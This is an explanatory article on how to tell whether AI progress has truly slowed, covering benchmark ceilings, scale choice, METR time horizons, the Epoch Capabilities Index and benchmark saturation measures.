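# How to tell whether AI progress has really slowed: plateaus, benchmark ceilings, S-curves and noise

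## What a claim of an AI plateau says, and what can imitate one

An AI plateau is a period in which the best AI systems stop or nearly stop improving. Commentators have repeatedly announced one since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, often after a disappointing release or a flat stretch on a chart. Whether they are right matters outside the field because investment plans and government rules depend on guesses about how capable these systems will be in a few years.

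Most of the evidence comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. A developer or an outside tester runs successive models (trained AI systems such as GPT-5) on a benchmark and plots their scores against their release dates. A flat line on such a chart may mean that models have stopped improving, but it may also result from the test, the choice of models or chance, and the chart alone is rarely enough to tell which.

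A slowdown is a lasting fall in the rate of progress on a stated measure. A plateau is a slowdown that brings progress on that measure close to zero. Both words describe a rate, so neither a new record nor a few months without one is enough to show whether progress has slowed.

Arguments about what comes next usually involve two curves, the exponential and the S-curve. A quantity that grows exponentially multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time, so the time it takes to double is constant. An S-curve, or logistic curve, begins in almost the same way, then levels off at a ceiling. Its formula is y(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀))), where L is the ceiling, k sets the steepness and t₀ is the time of the inflection point, when y reaches half of L and the curve stops getting steeper. The proportional growth rate is k(1 − y/L), so at 5% of the ceiling it is still 95% of its original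 value, and the curve looks very much like an exponential.

Charts of AI progress often plot a frontier series, which is the best result available at each date. The series rises when a new result beats the record and stays flat otherwise, so it will have some flat stretches however fast the field advances.

### How the time horizon and the ECI work

Any one benchmark covers a narrow range of difficulty, so people who study progress over several years prefer measures that span many tasks. Two of these measures come up often in arguments about plateaus.

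One is the time horizon, which expresses a model's ability as a length of human work. METR, a nonprofit testing group, explains its method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR has more than a hundred self-contained tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most of them, it pays skilled professionals to do the work as quickly as they can and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length. For the rest, it uses expert estimates or times from its own quality checks.

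Next, METR connects the model to software tools, so that it can act on a computer, and runs it six times on each task. Reviewers look for runs that earned a pass by exploiting the scoring. Models mostly succeed on short tasks and fail on long ones, and METR fits a logistic curve to that decline. In symbols, p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β), where p is the probability of success, t is the length of the task, and β controls how sharply success drops as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. If β were 1, a model with a four-hour horizon would finish 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of sixteen-hour tasks. (This curve relates success to task length for a single model. Whether progress over the years follows an S-curve is a separate matter.)

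A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours, not to how long the model works. When AI agents succeed, they are typically several times faster than people. The even chance of success is an average across tasks of that length, and the chance on a particular task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that it always succeeded on roughly a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The human times are also those of a newcomer to the project, such as a freelance contractor, who needs longer than someone who already knows the code.

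The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) instead combines existing benchmarks. The research group Epoch AI built it because benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning that the best models all score about the same and the test no longer separates them. No single test can usefully compare the models of 2023 with those of 2026, but models with scores on several tests can link easier tests to harder ones. In March 2023 GPT-4 scored 92% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and 1% on a mock version of the AIME, an American mathematics competition. In August 2025 GPT-5 scored up to 91% on the mock AIME and 27% on FrontierMath, a much harder set. Because both models have scores on the mock AIME, it links GSM8K to FrontierMath.

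Epoch AI fits all such results at once using item response theory, a statistical method that estimates the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of questions together. The method gives each model one ability score and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope. The slope reflects how widely the benchmark's problems vary in difficulty. Together, these values best reproduce the full set of scores. One edition used 1,123 scores for 147 models on 39 benchmarks.

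The ECI scale has no natural unit. Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and scores every other model relative to those two. Each new fit shifts the other scores somewhat. OpenAI's o3 scored about 144 in an edition whose newest models date from September 2025, and 147 in Epoch AI's data of September 2026. A chart that mixed editions could show a small rise or fall caused only by the refitting.

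### Completing a vague claim

Suppose someone wrote "AI progress has stalled" at the end of August 2026. Nobody could check this claim without knowing which measure, scale, group of models and period it refers to, and which earlier pace it compares that period with. Changing any of these can reverse the answer.

Whether progress appears to have slowed can depend on the measure. On GSM8K, no later model in Epoch AI's table beats the 92% that GPT-4 reached in March 2023, while on the mock AIME the best score rose from 1% to 91% in under two and a half years. The scale can matter as much. If a time horizon grew from one hour to two, three and then four in successive years, it would gain an hour every year, but its yearly growth factor would fall from 2 to 1.33. This would look like steady progress on an ordinary axis but a slowdown on a logarithmic one, where equal distances stand for equal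 factors.

Whether AI seems to have plateaued can depend heavily on which models are counted. In Epoch AI's September 2026 data, Google's best ECI score stayed at 154.6 from 19 February to 13 August, while the best score from any company rose from 156.2 to 162.5. It would have been fair to say that Google's listed models had stalled over that half-year, but not that AI as a whole had.

The measured pace of progress depends on the period chosen. In the 50 weeks after GPT-4's release, the gain was 0.3 points, from GPT-4 to Claude 3 Opus. A line through the record scores from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, rises by 6 points a year. Whether that is slow depends on the comparison. It was the normal pace for that earlier group of models, but it is less than half of the 14 points a year that the frontier has gained since September 2024.

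Stated in full, the August complaint might read: "The top ECI score among publicly released models did not rise between 9 June and 1 September 2026, after rising about 14 points a year since September 2024." This version can be checked, and Epoch AI's data support it. Claude Fable 5 set a record of 162.5 on 9 June, and no later model in the September data beat it.

The flat stretch is still poor evidence of a slowdown. At the earlier pace, twelve weeks would have added about three points, which is only half the width of the 90% interval around Fable 5's own score (159.3 to 165.8). The flat stretch was real, but it was too short to call a slowdown, because by mid-November two models had passed the June record by wide margins.

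### What else can produce a flat stretch

An unsuitable scale can bend a steady trend, as the time horizon example shows, but a benchmark ceiling, the highest score a test can register, flattens it completely. The ceiling is often below 100% because some of the answer keys are wrong. Scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, rose from 60% to near 100% in one year, according to OODA Loop's *The 2026 AI Index Report*, so they have almost no room left to rise, however capable later models are. Measures made of many tasks also have limits. In May 2026, METR added a notice that time horizons above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had.

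People, like tests, can miss progress. Someone who asks a chatbot only for things it already did well two years ago will notice little change and sincerely report that nothing has improved.

A chart can also stay flat because the newest models are missing from it. Companies release models at irregular intervals and may hold back their strongest ones. Testers also fall behind. METR needs at least one to two weeks for an evaluation and skips some releases entirely. In May 2026, it had no time horizon for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. METR warns readers not to treat its list as a complete record of the most capable models.

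Noise is harder to see because published charts often show one dot per model and omit the uncertainty. GPT-5.5 Pro, from April 2026, has an ECI score of 161.7, and Claude Fable 5, from June, has 162.5. Their 90% intervals overlap almost completely, so nobody could tell from those two scores alone whether the frontier had moved several points or not at all.

Progress may also really slow down because its inputs are growing more slowly. These inputs include computing power, data, researchers' work and, increasingly, the labor of AI systems themselves. In that case, a chart showing a slowdown is correct, but it can mislead people about the cause. The methods may work as well as ever, and progress may recover when inputs grow faster again.

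The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, slower than during a surge in 2023, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. Construction time can also limit growth in computing power. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* puts the time to build a data center at one to two years, and up to three for a very large one, so each further jump in scale takes longer to arrive.

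These are reasons to be slow to accept a plateau, but not to dismiss one quickly, because it is just as easy to miss a real slowdown behind rising scores. In Epoch AI's table, Claude Opus 4.1 scores 40% on the mock AIME when it answers directly and 69% when it is allowed extra text to work through the problem. A chart that dated these results a month apart would show a 29-point gain, even though the model was the same. Scores can also rise on tidy, automatically marked tasks while messier work lags behind. METR found that AI agents perform substantially worse when their work is scored holistically rather than algorithmically.

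### The position in late 2026

The ECI shows no plateau at the frontier. Epoch AI's figure of 14 points a year comes from a straight line fitted to thirteen successive record-holders, from o1-mini in September 2024 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. *The Epoch Brief - November 11, 2026* reported a new record of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, up from 169 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Extended to that week, the line reaches 168, with a 90% prediction interval from 164.5 to 174.1. The new record is about six points above the line, or roughly five months ahead of it, and just inside that interval. The comparison is approximate because the 174 comes from a later edition of the index than the line does.

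A seemingly authoritative statement to the contrary appeared that same week. The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), a Stanford project that asks a panel of experts to assess the field every five years, published its third report on 10 November. Constantin (2026) covered it in *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road*. Scaling here means building AI with ever more computing power and data. According to Constantin, the panel thinks that new, high-quality data is running short and that computing power for the most advanced models costs too much.

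The panel's twelve takeaways are narrower than the headline. Smith (2026) lists them in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*. According to the first, scaling "is running into data and compute constraints", which is moving the frontier toward reasoning and inference-time compute, the computing power a model uses while working on an answer. According to the twelfth, the pace of the past five years is unprecedented, and readers should expect as many surprises in the next five if that pace continues. The takeaways describe pressure on inputs and a change of method, but they include no measure on which ability has stopped rising.

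Another Stanford publication, HAI's annual collection of data on the field, *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), points the other way. OODA Loop gives its headline finding as capability "accelerating, not plateauing". The two documents are compatible because progress can speed up while one way of producing it gets harder, provided that another way takes over.

The panel's case about inputs is so far stronger for data than for computing power. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Spending on that scale fits the complaint about cost, but it is hardly a sign that the supply has run out. It is harder to tell whether each extra dollar still buys as much progress as before. The ECI can't be used to test this for the older approach of training with more data and more computing power, because Epoch AI ends its trend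 for models without reasoning at GPT-4.5, in February 2025, and counts every later release as a reasoning model.

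## Choosing the scale on which progress is measured

Suppose the best time horizon is one hour in the first year, then two, four and eight hours in the next three. On a linear axis, the curve bends upward because the yearly gains are one, two and four hours. On a logarithmic axis, the points lie on a straight line because the horizon doubles each year. Both charts are accurate, and whether this counts as acceleration or steady progress depends on which measure matters, the hours gained or the growth factor.

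Test scores leave even more room for disagreement. Suppose the best accuracy on a benchmark rises from 80% to 90% in one year and to 95% in the next.

| Scale | Start | After one year | After two years | First change | Second change | Apparent trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 90% | 95% | +10 points | +5 points | Slowdown |
| Error rate | 20% | 10% | 5% | Halves | Halves | Steady |
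| Log-odds | 1.39 | 2.20 | 2.94 | +0.81 | +0.75 | Slight slowdown |
| Right answers per wrong one | 4 | 9 | 19 | +5 | +10 | Acceleration |

The log-odds of a score p are ln(p / (1 − p)), the natural logarithm of the values in the last row. The scale is symmetric around 50%, so going from 5% to 10% adds 0.75, the same as going from 90% to 95%. Close to 100%, each halving of the error rate adds about 0.69 (ln 2), so if the error rate halves at regular intervals, the log-odds rise at a nearly constant rate.

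Which row to use depends on what the answers are for. If every right answer is worth the same, accuracy is the natural scale, and the second year brought half as much progress as the first. If a person has to find and repair each mistake, the error rate tracks the amount of work that takes. If an AI agent has to get twenty such steps right in a row, and success at each step is independent of the others, it would finish 1% of its tasks at the start, 12% after one year and 36% after two, so its owner would gain more in the second year than in the first.

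Ethan Mollick, a professor of management at the Wharton School, published charts with exponential curves drawn through percentage scores on four benchmarks. The Substack post *Large language models are not improving exponentially* points out that such curves soon pass 100%, the highest possible score. The curve for GDPval, a test against human experts, doubled every 237 days and would pass 100% within about six weeks. The post interprets the same charts as S-curves, and therefore as evidence that improvement is slowing.

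The objection to the exponential curves is sound, but the second conclusion also depends on the scale. If the ceiling L in the formula for an S-curve is 100%, the log-odds of the score are k(t − t₀), so the curve that flattens in percentage points rises at a constant rate in log-odds.

### Order, intervals and ratios

An ordinal scale only ranks values. On an interval scale, equal differences also represent equal amounts. In degrees Celsius, for example, the step from 10 to 20 equals the step from 20 to 30, although 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C. A ratio scale adds a true zero, which makes "twice as much" meaningful, as with length, time or temperature in kelvins.

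Saying that model B is better than model A requires only a ranking. Saying that progress has slowed requires at least an interval scale, because it compares one gain with another, and saying that a model is "twice as capable" requires a ratio scale. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) reported that, according to METR, AI is "getting twice as good" roughly every seven months. The doubling was in the length of the tasks. Task length in hours is on a ratio scale, but an AI that can complete tasks twice as long is not necessarily twice as good. The figure in EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) is a ratio of two slopes on an Anthropic index, so it holds only if equal steps on that index represent equal gains.

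Changing the scale can change how a trend bends, but not whether it rises or falls. Let y be the measure and z = g(y) the same data on another scale, where g is smooth and always rising. Then z′ = g′(y)·y′ and z″ = g″(y)·(y′)² + g′(y)·y″. If y rises at a constant rate, y″ is zero and z bends the same way as g. So if the scores give only an order, a gradual bend in the trend has no meaning, because a different g could straighten or reverse it.

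Two features of a trend stay the same when the scale changes. If y stops moving, z stops too, so a complete standstill shows up on any scale, provided the test could still have registered a gain. If the slope of y suddenly halves, the slope of z halves at the same moment. An abrupt break is therefore better evidence of a change of pace than a gentle curve is, unless the scale itself has a kink at that point.

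Epoch AI says that equal gains on the ECI should, in theory, be equally impressive, so a rise from 100 to 110 should match one from 140 to 150. It adds that other things people care about need not increase linearly with the ECI. When the index launched, five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon. If that conversion still holds, the recent gain of 14 points a year amounts to 2.8 doublings a year, or one every 4.3 months. The same progress can therefore appear as a straight line on the ECI and as a steep exponential in the time horizon, which is measured in hours.

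### Lewis's case against every available axis

Gregory Lewis thinks that none of these scales measures general capability. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that a score is an imperfect measure of some trait, such as skill at answering maths questions, and that this trait is only related to what people care about, such as being good at maths. Scores can put people in the right order even if both links are loose, but the sizes of the gaps are meaningful only if both links are almost exact. Someone who gets 6 out of 10 is probably better at maths than someone who gets 4, but nobody would conclude that they are 50% better.

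Lewis considers each candidate scale. Chess-style ratings can form a true ratio scale, but only for the odds of winning. For example, a model that beats another 99.9% of the time in programming contests is not a thousand times better at programming.

The ECI predicts a model's score on a benchmark as σ(α(C − D)), where C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is its slope and σ is the logistic function. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, scores of 27%, 50% and 88% put a model at −1, 0 and 2 relative to the difficulty. These distances depend on the choice of σ, and the data give little reason to prefer the logistic function. Epoch AI's researchers tried a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, and it fitted about equally well (R² of 0.8683, against 0.8641 for the logistic curve).

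Lewis considers that problem minor because the broad trend would look much the same. The assumption that every benchmark follows the same curve, apart from a shift and a stretch, is more troubling. Without it, the scores give only a ranking, so the method can distinguish a real stall from a change in the tests only to the extent that the assumption is true.

Lewis suggests that the time horizon may grow exponentially because it is measured in hours. The time a person needs seems to grow exponentially with a task's difficulty relative to that person's ability. METR's own engineers, for example, were about ten times as fast as outside contractors at maintaining METR's code, but few people would call them ten times as capable. If hours measured capability directly, AI would have improved more between Claude Opus 4.5, with a horizon of 293 minutes, and Opus 4.6, with one of 719, than from the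 beginning of AI research to Opus 4.5. This is a good argument against treating raw hours as capability, but it is much weaker against using the logarithm of hours, on which the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 is an ordinary 1.3 doublings.

Lewis's most important point for anyone judging a trend is that two measures can agree because both have a kink in the same place. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the ECI's growth rate rose by 90% in April 2024 and calls this consistent with a 40% rise for METR's time horizon that October, but the two measures may share such a kink.

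Many new benchmarks appeared from 2024 on, mostly in maths, coding and multi-step reasoning, and Lewis found that their slopes in the ECI were on average about 1.5 times those of older ones. METR's tasks also come from different collections. Roughly the easiest quarter are single short actions, while most of the rest are longer jobs that require many actions. As with the twenty-step agent above, a small gain on each step produces a large gain on the whole job. Steady progress could therefore appear to speed up as models moved from the short tasks to the long ones, and METR's trend steepens at about that point. On this account, both measures sped up because testers began testing reasoning models on tasks that require reasoning.

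Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found a speed-up on three of four measures but none on WeirdML, a machine-learning test. The WeirdML result fits this account, since Lewis notes that WeirdML is a single benchmark with a shallow slope and no such seam. It also fits Epoch AI's suggestion that recent training did not target the kind of work WeirdML tests, in which models get five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch AI adds that it had only about a year of earlier data.

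Lewis calls the evidence for a shared artefact far from conclusive. He expects the ECI's speed-up to survive a different choice of σ, and to shrink only mildly if the fit used only benchmarks older than the models. So the acceleration is probably real, but the two measures confirm each other less strongly than they seem to, and this would also be true if both showed a slowdown. The ECI's earlier pace of 6 points a year and its recent pace of 14 also fall on opposite sides of this possible kink, so comparing them is riskier than comparing rates within the period since September 2024.

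### Why people use these scales anyway

An imperfect scale can still help to predict results that were not used to build it. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd used the correlation between Anthropic's version of the ECI and METR's time horizons to estimate a horizon for Claude Mythos. Successful predictions of this kind show that the scale captures something beyond the tests used to build it, though they do not prove that its intervals are equal.

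Another advantage of the time horizon is that its unit means something outside the test. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (METR, 2025) introduced it because "the real-world meaning of benchmark performance remains unclear". An employer can put a price on eight hours of an engineer's work, but not on five points on the ECI.

The growth rate is also more reliable than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworks METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. On a logarithmic axis, multiplying every horizon by the same factor shifts the line without changing its slope. METR may have given the harder tasks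 to more skilled people, a bias that could change the slope and has not been tested.

A scale based on human time is still easy to overinterpret. Thomas Kwa of METR warns that doubling the horizon does not double the amount of work AI can take over, because the remaining failures tend to be more complicated and take people longer to fix. Horizons also depend on the type of task, and were 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight than for software tasks.

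Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons estimated from the ECI with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 and 41 times as long as the companies' own. If those ratios stayed constant, the growth rate would be the same on either measure. But Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. This matters more for judging pace, because it suggests that the growth rate may differ between test tasks and real work.

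### The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

METR's data can partly show whether equal steps in log time are equally hard for AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) studied this in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, using results for 228 tasks and 26 AIs. Their baseline is a version of METR's method in which an AI's log-odds of success on a task are α − β log₂ t, where t is the time the task takes a human, α is the AI's ability, and β is the same for every AI. In this model, each doubling of task length adds the same amount of difficulty, whether from one minute to two or from five hours to ten.

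Their first model replaces log₂ t with f(log₂ t), where f is a monotone spline, a smooth, never-decreasing curve built from several pieces. This function converts human time into difficulty for AI. All the AIs share one f, and the data determine its shape.

The second model uses item response theory. It gives each task its own difficulty, made up of f(log₂ t), a deviation shared by similar tasks and a deviation for that task alone. Repeated attempts by one AI at one task tend to end the same way, and the model allows for this. If the attempts were independent, about 60% of the sets of attempts would be all successes or all failures, but 83% were.

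To compare the models, Nguyen and Fithian divided the tasks into five groups, keeping similar tasks together, and predicted the results in each group from a fit to the other four. Both new models scored better than the baseline on all twelve accuracy measures. Much of the improvement came from AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mostly from the GPT-4 era. For the strongest AIs, the baseline and the two new models gave nearly the same curves.

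The fitted f is almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere, so tasks that take people half an hour are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look equally large on a logarithmic axis.

Suppose, for example, that an AI's ability grows at a constant rate and its horizon doubles every six months wherever f is straight, but f is one-fifth as steep between 2 and 30 minutes. That stretch contains 3.9 doublings, which would normally take 23 months. The AI would cross it in under five months, then go back to doubling its horizon every six. An observer would see a sharp acceleration followed by a sharp slowdown, even though the AI's ability had improved at the same rate throughout.

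METR's published chart shows no such burst, probably because METR assumed a straight line and so drew what seems to be a good chart of ability, labelled in hours. When Nguyen and Fithian plotted the abilities from their second model directly, after a simple rescaling, the points were almost identical to METR's horizons (R² = 0.996), and closer to them than the new model's own horizons were. This correction changes the meaning of the labels in the middle of the chart, but the steady upward trend remains, and Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute it.

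They assume that the tasks are representative and that the human times are meaningful and well measured. They also can't tell whether f flattens or steepens again beyond the longest tasks, which are about 30 hours long. If f is steep there, steady progress could look like a slowdown, and if it is flat, horizons could grow rapidly despite a real slowdown.

### Fixing the scale first

An analyst who can choose any scale can make almost any rising series look like a slowdown. The remedy is to choose the scale before looking at the trend, explain why it suits the question, and report whether the conclusion holds on another reasonable scale. A scale is reasonable if someone could defend it without knowing which conclusion it supports. Even Lewis grants that capability is closer to linear in the ECI than in the ECI raised to the 250th power.

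Two analyses of the time horizon used different scales and reached opposite conclusions. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-curve to raw hours and concluded that growth had passed its inflection point in June 2025, whereas Epoch AI used the logarithm of hours and found acceleration. Epoch AI chose its main test in advance, comparing how well each curve predicted results up to six months ahead, and reported the one measure that disagreed. Its reason for using the logarithm, that progress looks roughly linear on that scale, was weaker because it is partly a conclusion about the trend. A reason that doesn't depend on the trend is that the tasks range from seconds to many hours, so a fit to raw hours would reflect little except the few longest horizons.

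Suppose an analyst studying the benchmark that went from 80% to 90% to 95% chose the error rate in advance because people have to repair every mistake. The report could then read: "The error rate halved in both years, so we find no slowdown on our chosen scale. The yearly gain fell by 8% when measured in log-odds and by half when measured in percentage points."

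## Checking whether the benchmark has reached its ceiling

A fixed set of questions turns perfectly steady progress into a curve that flattens. The logistic formula of item response theory, which the ECI applies to whole benchmarks, shows why. For a single question, it gives the probability p of a correct answer, where a is the slope:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(ability − difficulty)))

Suppose a is 1, all the questions are equally hard, and the best model's ability starts two units below their difficulty and rises by one unit a year. Its scores over seven years are 12%, 27%, 50%, 73%, 88%, 95% and 98%, so the yearly gains are 15, 23, 23, 15, 7 and 3 points. Someone who saw only the last four scores would think progress was slowing sharply, although ability rose by the same amount every year.

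The slope of the curve is a·p(1 − p), where p is the score. With a = 1, the score rises at a rate of 25 percentage points per unit of ability when it is 50%, but at less than 5 when it is 95% and about 2 when it is 98%.

Real tests mix easy and hard questions, so the overall score is the average of many such curves, one for each question. The table tracks the same steadily improving model on three tests. The difficulty scale is set so that the first test has difficulty 0.

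| Difficulty of the questions | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Year 6 | Year 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at 0 | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% | 95% | 98% |
| Evenly from −6 to +6 | 33% | 42% | 50% | 58% | 67% | 75% | 82% |
| Half at −4, half at +4 | 44% | 48% | 50% | 52% | 56% | 63% | 75% |

On the second test, the score rises by about 8 points every year, so steady progress looks steady. But the test is less sensitive, because one unit of ability near the middle adds 8 points instead of 23. The third test has a gap in difficulty between its easy half and its hard half. Its score rises only from 44% to 56% over four years, while the model has mastered the easy half but can't yet do the hard half, and then it climbs quickly. An observer might report a plateau and then a breakthrough, but both would come from the choice of questions.

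When a benchmark score is flat, readers can check, in this order, how high the score could have gone, how many valid questions remain, whether the best models still differ, what harder tests show and how consistently the models succeed.

### Estimating the highest possible score

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects, from law to virology. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that GPT-3 scored 43.9% when the test came out in 2020, GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, GPT-4o 88.7% in 2024 and GPT-4.1 90.2% in 2025. Since 2024, all the leading models have scored between 88% and 93%, and AI companies have stopped reporting the results. Scores rose by more than 42 points from 2020 to 2023 but by less than 4 from 2023 to 2025, which looks like a plateau.

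MMLU could hardly have shown much more progress, because some of its questions are faulty. Gema, Leang and colleagues had 14 experts re-check 5,700 questions, 100 from each subject, for *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024). They found faults in more than 9% of the sample and estimated that 6.49% of the full test is faulty. Some questions had the wrong answer in the key, and others had several right answers or none. One econometrics question refers to an "equation 16" that isn't shown. In a formal logic question, (F ∧ L) ∧ ¬C is marked correct but F ∧ L ∧ ¬C is marked wrong, although they mean the same thing.

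This puts the ceiling near 93.5%, but the estimate is rough because a model can match the answer key on a faulty question. This can happen by luck, because the question is merely unclear, or because the model has memorized the key. In virology, 57% of the questions the experts examined were faulty, yet ten strong models scored 55% to 60% on the subject, more than the 43% they could have reached by answering only the valid questions correctly. On the valid questions, the same models scored 86% to 93%. A score well above the estimated ceiling is therefore a reason to suspect memorization.

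When scores are close to the ceiling, the calculated rate of progress depends heavily on where the ceiling is, and nobody knows that to within a point. From GPT-4 to GPT-4.1, the share of MMLU questions missed fell by 28%, from 13.6% to 9.8%. If the ceiling is 93.5%, the distance to it fell by 54%, from 7.1 points to 3.3. If the ceiling is 95%, because models match some of the faulty answer keys, the distance fell by 44%.

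### Counting the valid questions that remain

A direct check is to look at the questions the best model still gets wrong. Suppose the best model on a 500-question test answers 420 correctly in the first year, 458 in the second and 473 in the third. The best score rises from 84% to 91.6% and then 94.6%, so the yearly gain shrinks from 7.6 points to 3. Experts examine the 27 questions the latest model missed and find that 18 are faulty.

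Nine valid questions remain, so later models can gain at most 1.8 points by answering correctly. If the earlier models also lost points on those 18 invalid questions, the number of valid questions missed fell from 62 to 24 to 9. That is a factor of about 2.6 each year, so progress measured by the error rate on valid questions didn't slow.

Checking only the questions the model missed takes less work, but it makes experts more likely to excuse the model's errors, and it overlooks wrong answer keys that the model happened to match. In a fairer audit, experts also check questions the model got right, without knowing which are which.

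### When a ceiling appears as wide error bars

METR's time horizon has no maximum score, but METR can still run out of hard enough tasks. In March 2026, it tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model. METR estimated a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. Only five of the 228 tasks in METR's suite were 16 hours or longer. METR called the result "at the upper end of what we can measure without new tasks".

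The interval is so wide because METR needs tasks on both sides of the 50% point to locate it. In a logistic model, the information a task gives about the position of the curve is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the model's chance of success. That is 0.25 for a task with even odds and about 0.02 for one the model passes 98% of the time, so one task with even odds gives about as much information as thirteen of the easier ones. Adding hundreds of short tasks that the model almost always passes would barely narrow the interval.

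As models improve, they become almost certain to succeed at most of the 228 tasks, and a handful of long tasks determine the result. Success on eight-hour tasks still rules out a short horizon, so the lower end of the interval remains fairly reliable. The upper end is less reliable because it depends on failures, and there are few of them left.

The problem had already appeared with Claude Opus 4.6, whose interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task might move the estimate from about 14 and a half hours to 8 or 20. Choices in the analysis also matter more near the limit. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a mistake that had inflated earlier models' horizons only slightly, but correcting it lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. The correction probably explains why Becker gave 14 and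 a half hours when METR's published figure was about 12.

If a model passed every task, it would score 100%, but the data would set no upper limit on its horizon. A shortage of hard questions can therefore produce a flat line on a chart of percentage scores and very wide error bars on a chart of horizons.

The way an analyst plots such results can create a false plateau or a false burst of progress. If three successive models each had a horizon of "at least 16 hours", plotting all three at exactly 16 would show a plateau caused entirely by the test. Plotting the raw estimates instead could show a burst of progress caused by one lucky task. Analysts should treat such results as lower bounds when they fit a trend. METR says its suite could still identify a model far more capable than the public ones, so it could detect a very large jump, but hardly a change of pace.

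### Why long tasks are hard to build

Adding long tasks narrows the intervals. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, which introduced the 228 tasks in January 2026, raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The upper end of Claude Opus 4.5's interval then fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But METR had measured human times for only five of those 31 tasks and estimated the rest. ErnestScribbler found that allowing for the uncertainty in human times widens the intervals by a further 14%.

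Measuring those times is expensive. METR pays at least $50 an hour, so Lee puts the cost of one person's attempt at a 160-hour task at $8,000 or more. Even with the money, it would be hard to find experienced programmers who can leave their jobs for several weeks.

METR can't get around this by joining short tasks together. A thousand one-hour maths problems could be divided among a thousand people, so METR counts them as a one-hour task done a thousand times. In a real long task, each step depends on what came before, as when every repair to a complex system reveals a new fault. Work that lasts for weeks is also hard to turn into a test with a clear pass mark, because it tends to involve other people and changing goals, and experts may disagree about whether the result is any good.

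METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already called the enlarged suite "nearly saturated". METR added much longer tasks in November, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

### Testing whether the best models still differ

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated when the best models are statistically indistinguishable and score close to the highest the test allows. If the models cluster well below that limit, the paper calls the benchmark stagnated.

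A saturated test can't show whether models are still improving. A real plateau would look like stagnation, but noise or a badly designed test can also cause stagnation. Stagnation can also end. In conference slides with the same title, Akhtar and Reuel (2026) give the first version of ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, as an example of stagnation that a new kind of model can overcome.

Their saturation index compares the best score, s₁, with the fifth best, s₅:

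SE = √( s₁(1 − s₁)/m + s₅(1 − s₅)/m )

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

Index = e^(−R²)

SE is the standard error of the gap, so R is the gap measured in units of noise. An index near 1 means the gap is tiny compared with the noise. Akhtar and colleagues count 0.7 or more as high saturation, which means a gap of less than 0.6 standard errors. For m, the size of the test, they use the square root of the actual number of questions so that a few huge tests don't dominate the results.

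The choice of m has a large effect on the index. Suppose the five best models on the 500-question test score between 93.4% and 94.6%. With m = √500, or about 22, R is 0.17 and the index is 0.97, which counts as very high saturation. With m = 500, R is 0.80 and the index is 0.53, which is only moderate. Across the paper's own data, using the full number of questions hardly changed the order of the benchmarks (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18% of them stayed in the same saturation category.

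Of the 60 text benchmarks in the study, 29 had high or very high saturation. The benchmarks' ranking by saturation is more trustworthy than this count. The index also uses the best score so far as the ceiling, so a high value could mean that models have reached the true ceiling or that they have stalled below it. An analyst still has to estimate the ceiling separately.

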